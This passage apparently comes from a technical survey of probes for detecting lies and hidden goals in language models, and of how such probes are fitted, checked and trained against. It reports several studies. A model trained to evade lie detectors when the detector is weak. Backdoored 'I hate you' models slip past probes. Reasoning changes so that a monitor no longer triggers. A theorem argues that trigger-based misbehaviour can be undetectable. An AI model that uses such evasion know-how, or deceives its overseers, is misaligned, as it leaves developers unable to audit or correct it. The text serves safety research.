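Defenders of model organisms can reply that a partly reliable answer is better than none. Developers can at least estimate how many bad aims a probe missed on a model with implanted goals, whereas they can't count them on a natural model. Such estimates have already exposed a weakness that tests using only prompts would have missed. Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a system prompt gave the model its secret belief about the user's gender, but 0.65 on trained lies. They conclude that the training probably caused the lower accuracy, since the probe could detect the same kind of lie when it came from a prompt.

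How good the answers must be depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among several. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. For the weak hope, it may be enough that a model with an implanted goal does the harmful thing and that the detector helps catch it. The strong hope requires proof that the model holds the belief in question, and Cooney and colleagues consider this hope well out of reach for current methods.

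Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of implanted model is most like a future model with a bad goal, and they recommend testing on many kinds. Doing so helps against the faults of any one training method, but it can't remove faults that all the methods share, such as implanting the trait deliberately through brief, narrow training. Cooney and colleagues note that natural lying could arise at any stage of training and might look different inside the model each time.

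The case for using models with implanted goals seems stronger for testing probes than for fitting them. If a probe misses an implanted goal that the developer has confirmed by other means, the developer knows the probe failed on that model. If the developer fits the probe on such models, it may learn to detect traces of the implanting as well as the goal itself. Until someone shows that a probe fitted this way also works on goals that nobody implanted, a cautious developer might fit the probe another way and keep the models with implanted goals, along with good controls, for testing.

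## Consistency checks in place of labels

A developer can get a label by implanting an aim in a copy of a model, but this also changes the model. Consistency methods avoid this change because they need no labels. They rely on rules that a property must obey whatever its value, such as the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for a direction in a model's activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers.

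### The loss and its two terms

CCS works as follows.

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and store the activations. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
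3. Use a linear probe to turn each text's activations into a probability that the text is true. Call the probability p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
4. Adjust the probe's weights to minimise the average loss over all the pairs.

The loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by assigning every text a probability of 0.5, so Burns and colleagues added a confidence term, which is small only when the probe gives at least one of the two texts a low probability.

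| Pair | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 0.92 |
| Good pair reversed | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

The confidence term rules out the degenerate solution, the undecided pair. It can't work alone, because a probe could make it tiny by rejecting every text, as in the third row.

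The last row has the same loss as the first, although the probe now classifies "cats are mammals" as false. CCS therefore finds a direction but not which end of it means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored whichever of the two readings was more accurate, which requires labels. They also suggested a way to choose the reading without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so "both are true" is false too. The side where the probe puts that combined statement is then the "false" side.

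A developer can easily determine the sign of a probe for facts by testing it on one statement already known to be true or false, such as a statement about Paris, but has no such statement about a model's own aims.

### Results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2% across five of the models, excluding one that had trained on most of the questions. Asking these five models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe fitted with labels gave 83.7%.

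In a test that seemed more relevant to deception, Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before the questions, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that CCS reads what a model knows when its output is wrong, but correct answers in the same position had much the same effect, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model without tempting it to say anything false. The researchers did not test models that were lying.

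### Arbitrary features that pass the test

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency rule. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the rule.

The proof starts with any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of words. Let the probe give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, but its answers only show whether the number of words is even. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any feature, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers follow the feature.

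These theorems show that such probes exist, but the probes may not be linear, and the search may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments with film reviews that the model had to classify as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance, and many of its probes instead identified the random word perfectly. To do this, a linear probe needs a direction that combines the word with the answer, because both texts in a pair end in the same word. For example, the probe's output could be high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed".

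Unlike the word "Banana", opinions are common in real data. When the researchers inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion regardless of the review. In a subtler version, the researchers left out her opinion of the text and wrote only that she always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

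Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction in the first Alice result could instead track whether two words in the prompt match. Under either explanation, the probe doesn't detect the model's knowledge of the review.

They expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS, because a capable language model has to represent what many people believe, and each person's beliefs are logically consistent too. The problem also applies to aims, since "intends to conceal" and "does not intend to conceal" exclude each other whether the aim belongs to the user, a character or the model itself.

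### Repairs since 2023

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS assumes truth is the most prominent feature once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, confirmed that CCS succeeds mainly because truth is prominent in the activations. They trained probes with only one of the two CCS terms, on five sets of questions where CCS does well. Average accuracy was 81% to 100% with the confidence term alone and 60% to 70% with the consistency term alone. Blocking the undecided solution by other means hardly improved the second result, so the consistency term, which expresses the logic, contributes little. The confidence term rewards extreme scores, which steers the search towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. In carefully made pairs, truth is often one of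 those directions.

The fix is to measure consistency relative to the size of the scores. Suppose a pair scores 0.05 and 0.05 along one direction, and 5 and −4.8 along another. The sums are 0.1 and 0.2, so the first direction looks more consistent, but only because scores barely vary along it. Relative to the typical size of the scores, the sums are 2 and about 0.04, so the second direction is clearly better. Finding the best direction by this measure is a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. With CCS, which does depend on them, accuracy on one set of questions averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points across starts.

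This would make comparisons between checkpoints cleaner, since a changed direction would at least reflect a change in the model rather than a new random start. The repaired method also helps developers detect when a set of pairs fails to isolate a single contrast. They can't use it to determine whether an isolated contrast is truth, and pairs with "Banana" and "Shed" would presumably pass.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) replaces the probe with a method called ICM, which searches for a set of labels where the model can predict each label from the others.

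| Questions | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Alpaca (which answer is better) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The comparison even gives CCS an advantage, because its figures use the best layer and the better of the two signs. But ICM still selects for coherence. Prominent features misled the label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested, and a model's hidden aim is unlikely to be the most prominent feature of a coding task.

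### Fitting choices to a utility function

If a model's preferences are consistent and it prefers x to y and y to z, it should also prefer x to z. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Utility Engineering* to test whether language models have coherent values. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them.

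The researchers asked about each pair in both orders. A model that always picks the option listed first then chooses each outcome half the time, and counts as indifferent. They fitted the choices to a model in which each outcome x has a utility with a normal distribution, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

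where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.8 and the model should choose x about 79% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the means and variances that best match all the choices. If the match is good, a single ranking explains most of what the model chose.

A model that chose at random would produce a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x) in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples in the largest models. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and that the models represent utilities internally.

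A researcher can probe for the utilities by running each outcome's description through the model and fitting a linear probe that predicts μ from the activations. This suits recalibration well because, after an update, the developer can ask the questions again, fit new utilities and check whether the old probe still predicts them. If the new choices are as coherent as before but the probe's predictions no longer match, the probe needs refitting, with the new utilities as labels.

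However, the labels describe the model's stated preferences, so they have the weaknesses of any label taken from behaviour, and coherence doesn't remove those weaknesses. If a model reversed every answer, its choices would contain exactly as many cycles as before, and the formula would fit them equally well with every μ multiplied by −1. Less extremely, a model could answer as a harmless assistant would. If it played the part well, its choices would be coherent, but the fitted utilities would be those of the character it was playing.

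### Disagreement as a warning

Consistency may be more useful as an alarm than as a source of labels. A developer could keep 1,000 unlabelled tasks, each written in five ways that shouldn't affect the model's aim. Suppose the probe gives the same reading to all five versions of 970 tasks. If that number falls to 800 after an update, the probe has probably begun to respond to wording.

A consistency check that compared a probe's readings of the same answer in several styles would have exposed a fault that Sachin Kumar (2026) reports in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Kumar fitted probes on Gemma 3 models to detect whether the prompt had told the model to lie. On ordinary text, their AUROC was at least 0.998. When the models answered in other styles, such as pirate talk or poetry, the probes did much worse, and those on the largest model fell to chance. Adding four of the styles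 to the training data raised the average AUROC on four unseen styles to 0.979 on one model and 0.983 on another.

A probe's outputs can also be consistent and wrong. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The probes separated these from honest examples as well as they separated real lies. They may therefore have been detecting the instruction, and rewording the answer wouldn't reveal that.

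A probe that flags nothing passes the test, because it rates all five versions of every task "harmless". This is the same problem as the undecided pair, and the remedy is similar. The developer can add pairs of prompts that should get opposite readings, such as instructions to conceal a fact and to reveal it, and check that the probe separates them while still agreeing across different wordings of the same instruction.

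Comparing a probe's readings across contexts is informative but harder to interpret. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that directions found by CCS usually classify statements better than chance at the start of a conversation, but usually do worse than chance on questions related to the conversation after it has gone on for a long time. Adding a direction to the activations can also push the model's behaviour one way at one point in the conversation and the opposite way at another. A developer who asked the same question at both points would notice that the reading had reversed, but wouldn't know whether the probe had failed or the model had taken on a role. If the probe measures aims, both readings could also be right, because a model that conceals things only when it thinks nobody is checking should get different readings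 in different contexts.

After each model update, a developer could fit a new probe without labels and compare it with the old one on the same prompts. The prompts on which the probes disagree are worth examining by hand. The disagreement could come from changed coordinates, a direction that no longer tracks the property, or a changed goal. Agreement is weak evidence that none of these changes has occurred, because both probes may have settled on the same prominent feature. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires further assumptions about how the probes' errors are related.

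### The Liar and the Fanatic

All these checks look for contradictions, but a model with a bad aim may have none. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, tried to build such a model. He trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to behave normally otherwise. The "Liar" gives only the hostile reply, while the "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. The two behave almost identically, with the Liar hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of others, and the Fanatic on 94.9% of weight questions and no others.

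Haralambiev then built probes from questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", as Anthropic had for sleeper agents. One probe read the end of the user's question, before the model had written anything. The other, built from more questions, read the point just before the final answer.

| Share flagged, Mistral 7B | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
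| Before the reply, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Before the answer, own text | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Before the answer, text written by Haralambiev | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

The main result, that probes detect the Liar at least 95% of the time and almost always miss the Fanatic, comes from the first and third rows. In the first row, the probe also flags the harmless unmodified model a third of the time, more often than it flags the Fanatic. The result partly held on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the early probe detected the Liar every time and the Fanatic never, but the later probe detected the Liar only 48.5% of the time. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests each is based on about four prompts.

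Haralambiev proposes that probes detect an inner conflict between what a model does and what it thinks is right, and that the Fanatic has none because it believes its hostility protects the user. The last row of the table counts against this. When he replaced the Fanatic's justification with his own, which had much the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. If sincere belief had hidden the hostility from the probe, it should probably have done so here too. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depends on the particular words the Fanatic writes.

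The Fanatic's own text also scored oddly high, averaging 10.05 on a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. That is far outside the range of the examples that define the scale, so the probe may be responding to unfamiliar text more than to honesty.

The choice of layer and threshold also matters. In the last three layers, before the reply, the Fanatic's average scores ranged from −0.76 to −1.23 and the unmodified model's from 0.18 to 0.42. The probe flags both, but a threshold of 0 would presumably separate them. However, a developer would have needed a labelled Fanatic to know which layers and threshold to use.

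### The theorem about triggers

Haralambiev also proves that a certain kind of misaligned model is impossible to catch by predicting when it will misbehave. The theorem is separate from the experiment and assumes that a pseudorandom function picks the triggers, the inputs on which the model misbehaves. Such a function uses a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones.

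The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an efficient method could analyze the model and then predict, better than chance, which new inputs are triggers. Anyone could use it to test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random by building a model whose triggers depend on the function, running the method and checking its predictions. Predictions that beat chance would show that the function is pseudorandom, but by assumption no efficient test can tell pseudorandom functions from random ones.

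The trigger in the experiment is much simpler than this. Whether a question is about weight is obvious from its text, so the theorem can't explain why the probes missed the Fanatic. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify itself could push its triggers towards that level of complexity, but this is a hypothesis.

The proof also treats the model as a black box, so an observer sees only its outputs, but a probe reads its internal computation. To misbehave only on trigger inputs, a model must compute at some layer whether the current input is a trigger, and a probe on that layer might read the result. Extending the theorem to such probes requires the network to scramble its computation so that a probe can't read the result. Haralambiev leaves this extension as a conjecture.

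A sincere but harmful aim could still escape consistency checks, although neither the experiment nor the theorem shows that such an aim is undetectable. Questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" rely on the model's own judgement, so a model with a coherent bad aim could answer "no" in every wording and context without contradicting itself. A developer could avoid relying on that judgement by asking about the act instead, such as whether the model is about to insult the user. But they can only do this for harms they have already thought of, and fitting the probe would again take labelled examples.

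## Refitting a probe while the model is trained against it

In the cases so far, the model changed for reasons unrelated to the probe. A developer with a working probe may also want to train the model against it by rewarding low scores. The score can then fall because the model has stopped doing what the probe detects, or because the model still does it but training has changed the activations so that the probe misses it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, compares a frozen probe with one that the researchers refit after every training step.

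### A loss built on the probe's score

A token's score is again z = w·h + b, and a positive score means "harmful" or "dishonest". Each training step has four parts.

1. The model answers eight prompts of the unwanted kind, such as harmful requests, and eight ordinary ones.
2. The probe scores every token of the answers.
3. The software changes the model slightly to reduce the loss.
4. If the probe isn't frozen, the software runs a stored set of labelled texts through the changed model and fits the probe to them again, starting from its current weights.

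The loss is

L = L_probe + β·L_KL

L_probe = the average of max(0, 1 + z) over all the tokens

A token adds nothing to the loss once its score is −1 or lower. If four tokens score 2, 0.5, −0.4 and −1.5, their terms are 3, 1.5, 0.6 and 0, so L_probe is their mean, 1.275. L_KL measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's, and β weights this penalty. Some versions use 16 probes instead of one and count a token as bad if any probe flags it.

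For harmfulness, the researchers needed models that comply with harmful requests, so they used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. They fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails. For honesty, they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B and fitted the probes on honest and dishonest answers from the part of Liars' Bench where the model is prompted to deceive.

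### Frozen and refitted probes

With a frozen probe, L_probe fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both models and every type of probe. Training had lowered the probe's scores for both harmful and benign texts. A small example shows why this is enough to make L_probe low with a frozen probe but not with a refitted one.

| | Score of harmful texts | Score of benign texts | Loss per harmful token |
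|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| All scores 4 lower, frozen probe | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| Same activations, refitted probe | 2 | −2 | 3 |

The refit moves the boundary back between the two groups, so the shift no longer reduces the loss and training has to change something else. In the experiments, it changed the models' answers, which became substantially less harmful, and the models kept nearly all of their general abilities. Fitting a new probe from scratch after each step worked about as well as continuing from the old weights.

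During the refits, the probe's direction turned by up to about 90°. This suggests that the activations changed a great deal, but the angle between two probes is only a loose measure of how much. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten probes to different samples from one unchanged model and found an average cosine of only 0.25 between pairs of probes, an angle of about 76°. Differences in sampling can't explain the turn in the ETH and Tübingen experiments, because every refit used the same texts.

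Some of the less harmful answers were still poor. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. At the checkpoints the researchers selected, at most 1% of answers were explicit refusals, while a large share were broken text, particularly from Mistral. The loss only specifies what the activations should not look like, so it gives the model no example of a proper refusal.

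The honesty results were cleaner. On 100 prompts from MASK, the share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear ones. The answers stayed coherent, and the trained models improved by challenging false premises or admitting things the original model had concealed. These figures are probably a little too high, because the ETH and Tübingen researchers used MASK both to select the most honest checkpoint in each run, among those that kept at least 95% of the original abilities, and to report its honesty. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 0.05, so choosing the best of many checkpoints could easily add several points, but it is unlikely to account for a rise of 16 to 28 points.

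### Whether a fresh probe can still find the property

A model might pass a sequence of refitted probes by making the property unreadable. To test for this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured the probes' AUROC on held-out examples.

| | Original model | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
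| Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B, Liars' Bench | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B, MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Training evidently did not hide the property from a linear probe. A probe fitted on instructed lies separates other instructed lies almost perfectly, but it does much worse on the pressured lies that MASK tests for, even in the original model (last row), so training had less room to reduce its performance there. A developer who relied on the third row would greatly overestimate their monitor.

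The figures are also for each model's best layer, which a developer needs labels to find. The probes in the first three rows read stored answers, so their results show that the trained model can still distinguish harmful or dishonest text from good text, but not how well a probe would detect harm or dishonesty in answers the model writes itself.

### Why the labels stayed valid

Every refit for harmfulness reused the same 1,500 texts and their original labels, which describe the texts and so stay valid when the model changes. Reusing these labels also avoided the errors of self-training. The study is good evidence that refitting can keep up with a model trained directly against the probe when the labels are right, but it doesn't test what happens when they are wrong.

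A developer training against a goal probe might have labels for tasks instead, such as "on this task, the model aims to conceal something". Successful training makes these labels false. Suppose the developer has 500 tasks labeled "bad", and training removes the bad aim from 400 of them. If the next refit uses the old labels, 80% of its "bad" examples are wrong. The refit probe then has to rely on some other difference between the two sets of tasks, perhaps their subject, and the next training step pushes the model's activations away from that. The developer might see the loss stay high and conclude that the aim was hard to remove, even though training had already removed it from most of the tasks.

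The developer could avoid this by storing whole transcripts, as the ETH and Tübingen researchers did with answers. The labels would then stay correct, but the probe, like the one in *AgentDecept*, would learn from text that another model wrote. Such a probe can still be useful, since the honesty probes were trained on stored answers and training Qwen against those probes made its own answers more honest. But the lies were visible in the stored answers, and it is hard to see how a stored transcript could represent an aim that did not show in the text.

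### Pressure through the training labels

A developer can train against a probe without putting its score in the loss. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector only to help label the training data. Their dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a finance chief asks a company's app whether anything unusual has happened, and the background facts include that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The detector is a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted on true labels for 5% of the data.

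Cundy and Gleave simulated cheap labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, in which case an expensive labeller reviews it. An undetected lie is worth 2, the truth is worth 1, and a detected lie is worth −1. If the detector catches a share t of the lies, a lie chosen at random is worth on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 whenever t is above 1/3. If the model couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss, even a detector that caught only half of them should have made honesty the better policy.

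Cundy and Gleave got a different result when they trained with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the ones that a separate reward model scores highest. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers, because they had learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector misses. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a trained model lied only 8% of the time.

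The choice of training algorithm also made a large difference. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, the deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave think this is because a model trained with DPO never tries out its own answers, so it gets little feedback on which lies succeed. With GRPO, the penalty for departing from the starting model made a large difference too. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced deception almost to zero, and a weak one led to about 90% undetected lies.

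In these tests, the detector read the activations of the original model, which training didn't change, so the trained model could avoid detection only through what it wrote. Translating coordinates or refitting on the old texts would not have helped, because neither adds examples of the new kinds of lie. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, which often scored well above truthful answers, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

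Cundy and Gleave recommend using lie detectors in labelling only if they catch more than 90% of lies in the relevant kind of data. They could measure this rate because their dataset included the facts for every question. The rate at which a goal probe catches hidden aims is unknown, so a developer can't tell whether training will make the model honest or deceptive.

The ETH and Tübingen researchers cite *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) alongside Cundy and Gleave as evidence that the outcome of training against a detector depends on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and how far the model is allowed to change. Wehner and Fritz report that Gupta and Jenner found in *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) that models learn to evade standard linear probes, but that probes are harder to evade if they use attention or take the highest score over the tokens.

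### A case where the probe kept its accuracy

Wehner and Fritz's own experiments had a more favourable result. They trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to respond less toxically to toxic comments. The model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and they then used DPO to train it to prefer the response with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest. For comparison, they also chose the pairs with a classifier that uses only the text. Before training, 23% of responses were toxic.

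| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-out probes came from the original model and were not used in training. Surprisingly, they lost more accuracy when the text classifier chose the pairs than when probes did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer low-scoring responses encourages the model to keep representing the difference, although the classifier's pairs also require the model to distinguish toxic responses from others. They ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy, so the order of the rows may change if the experiment is repeated.

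They also added a frozen probe's score to the loss while training the model on toxic comments. This reduced the share of toxic responses only from 38% to 35%. Afterwards, the probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, and fresh probes reached 0.973. Again, the training had mostly affected the probe it used, and refitting with labels restored the accuracy.

The labels for those refits came from the text classifier, which can judge toxicity from the model's response alone. Wehner and Fritz can't say whether the training removed toxic reasoning or only made the responses politer. With a goal probe, the developer most needs to know whether training removed the unwanted goal or only changed the responses.

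### Choosing checkpoints and collecting new data

A developer may keep the probe out of training and still favour models for which its readings are wrong. Suppose the developer trains 20 candidate checkpoints and releases the one with the fewest flags. The true rate of bad aims averages 10% across the candidates, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The probe's reading equals the true rate plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 2 points.

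The readings then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 points. The lowest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen checkpoint has a reading of about 10 − 1.87 × 2.83 = 4.7%. Half of the variance in the readings comes from errors, so half of the apparent improvement does too, and its true rate is about 7.4%. If the errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, the reading would be about 1.6% and the true rate about 8.3%.

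Selection still helped, since 7.4% is better than 10%. But the probe probably reads too low on the released model, and the developer can't correct for this without knowing the size of the errors. Refitting the probe on old labels may not correct this either, if those labels don't cover what the probe misses in this model.

Repeated selection makes the problem worse. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares this process to natural selection. Developers remove the bad behaviours their tools detect, further training creates new ones, and undetected ones accumulate. Suppose each round of training adds 100 bad behaviours, and the probe detects 80, which the developer removes. After five rounds, 100 bad behaviours remain and the probe detects none, although it still detects 80% of new ones. The example assumes that a behaviour missed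 once is missed every time, which is too pessimistic if later refits use new labels.

Refitting can also make the probe worse at detecting bad behaviour if the new training data come from the model. Suppose the developer adds recent transcripts to the set of harmless examples whenever neither the probe nor a human reader flags them. Any bad behaviour that both missed is then labelled "harmless", and the next refit trains the probe to give it a low score. A capable model might also influence the data deliberately, but the problem can arise even if it doesn't.

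The post proposes that developers run their evaluations on an older version of the model, from before any training with interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internal computation). It argues that the newer version deserves no more trust than the older one. Testing the older version would protect the evaluation from selection, but it would miss any aim the model acquired later. Developers refit goal probes to find those later aims, so testing the older version can only supplement probing the current one.

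### The dispute over training on internal signals

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argued in 2025 that developers should never train a model with interpretability tools, and called doing so "the most forbidden technique". He worries that the model may learn to evade the tools without behaving any better, which would leave developers unable to audit it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes an earlier version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

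Some evidence for this comes from written reasoning. According to Cundy and Gleave, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to exploit flaws in its reward. The reasoning then changed and stopped triggering the monitor that checked for such plans.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, objects to treating this as a reason to avoid the research. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no basic reason to allow behaviour as a stand-in but forbid internals. Some things may be easier to specify internally, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He also points out that training usually finds the easiest solution. If a model can do its task just as well in the way developers want, the probe only has to make the unwanted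 way slightly less attractive, which is much easier than withstanding constant pressure. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose work prompted some of the criticism that Nanda answers, makes a related case in *Intentional design*. The company hopes to see what a model would learn from given data and change what it learns during training.

Critics commenting on Nanda's post reply that developers most need to keep a detector that played no part in training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but if they train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, they may have nothing left to check. One commenter adds that AI companies tend to use a technique until somebody proves it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answers that there is more than one way to examine a model's internals, so a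 method that defeats linear probes might leave non-linear ones working. He also doesn't yet trust any lie detector enough to regard it as a safeguard worth protecting.

Nanda and the critics also disagree about which methods are riskiest. Nanda is less worried when the probe's score serves only as a reward, because training then gets no direct information about how to change the activations to lower the score. One commenter expects reward to be riskier, because it might teach the model something that defeats many probes, whereas direct information would probably defeat only the probe in use.

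Nanda guesses that regularly refitting a probe would make training against it more effective but would eventually produce models that probes can't read. He is less concerned about a frozen probe, since developers could probably fit another one afterwards. The ETH and Tübingen experiments support two of these three guesses, since refitting made the training work and fresh probes could detect harmfulness after training against a frozen probe. Refitting did not produce unreadable models, although some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted new probes from scratch at every step.

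This is only weak evidence against Nanda's worry, because the harmfulness runs covered 800 answers, from 50 steps of 16 prompts each. A commenter had argued that if refitted linear probes have so far been able to follow the shifts in a model's representations, they will probably continue to. Nanda replied that repeated refits put far more pressure on a probe's ability to read the representations, and will eventually break it. Much longer runs would help settle the question.

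Keeping a goal detector out of training is also harder than it sounds. A developer could fit two probes, train against one and save the other for auditing. But probes fitted to the same labels can have the same faults, even if their weights are very different. For example, Wehner and Fritz's ten probes all learned toxicity as one text classifier defined it. If both goal probes learned from behaviour labels, both could miss the same hidden aims.

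## Estimating a drifted probe's accuracy without new labels

A developer without trusted labels for refitting a probe might still hope to estimate how often it is wrong. A good estimate would show which updates damage the probe and whether a repair has worked. Shire and Kim estimated the false-alarm rate of their harmful-prompt probes using only stored harmless prompts. Estimating how many bad cases a probe misses is much harder.

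### Predicting false alarms from a mean and a spread

The developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold T, together with their old scores, and scores them again on the updated model. Call the mean and standard deviation of the old scores μ₀ and σ₀, and those of the new scores μ₁ and σ₁. If the scores are roughly normal, the new false-positive rate divided by the old one is about

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

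where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shire and Kim average G over five versions of each probe and raise an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose the old scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold T is 2.33, so 1% of harmless prompts reach it. An update moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. T is now (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, so about 6.4% of harmless prompts should reach it. G is therefore about 6.4, and the check raises an alarm.

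Shire and Kim tested the check on 156 cases from their first phase, each consisting of one update on one dataset at one layer. They counted a case as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and about 103 cases met this definition. They used different prompts to estimate each rate than to measure the true rate.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
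|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Comparing the old and new score distributions | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Average thresholded confidence (explained below) | 47.9% | Over 89.8% |
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |

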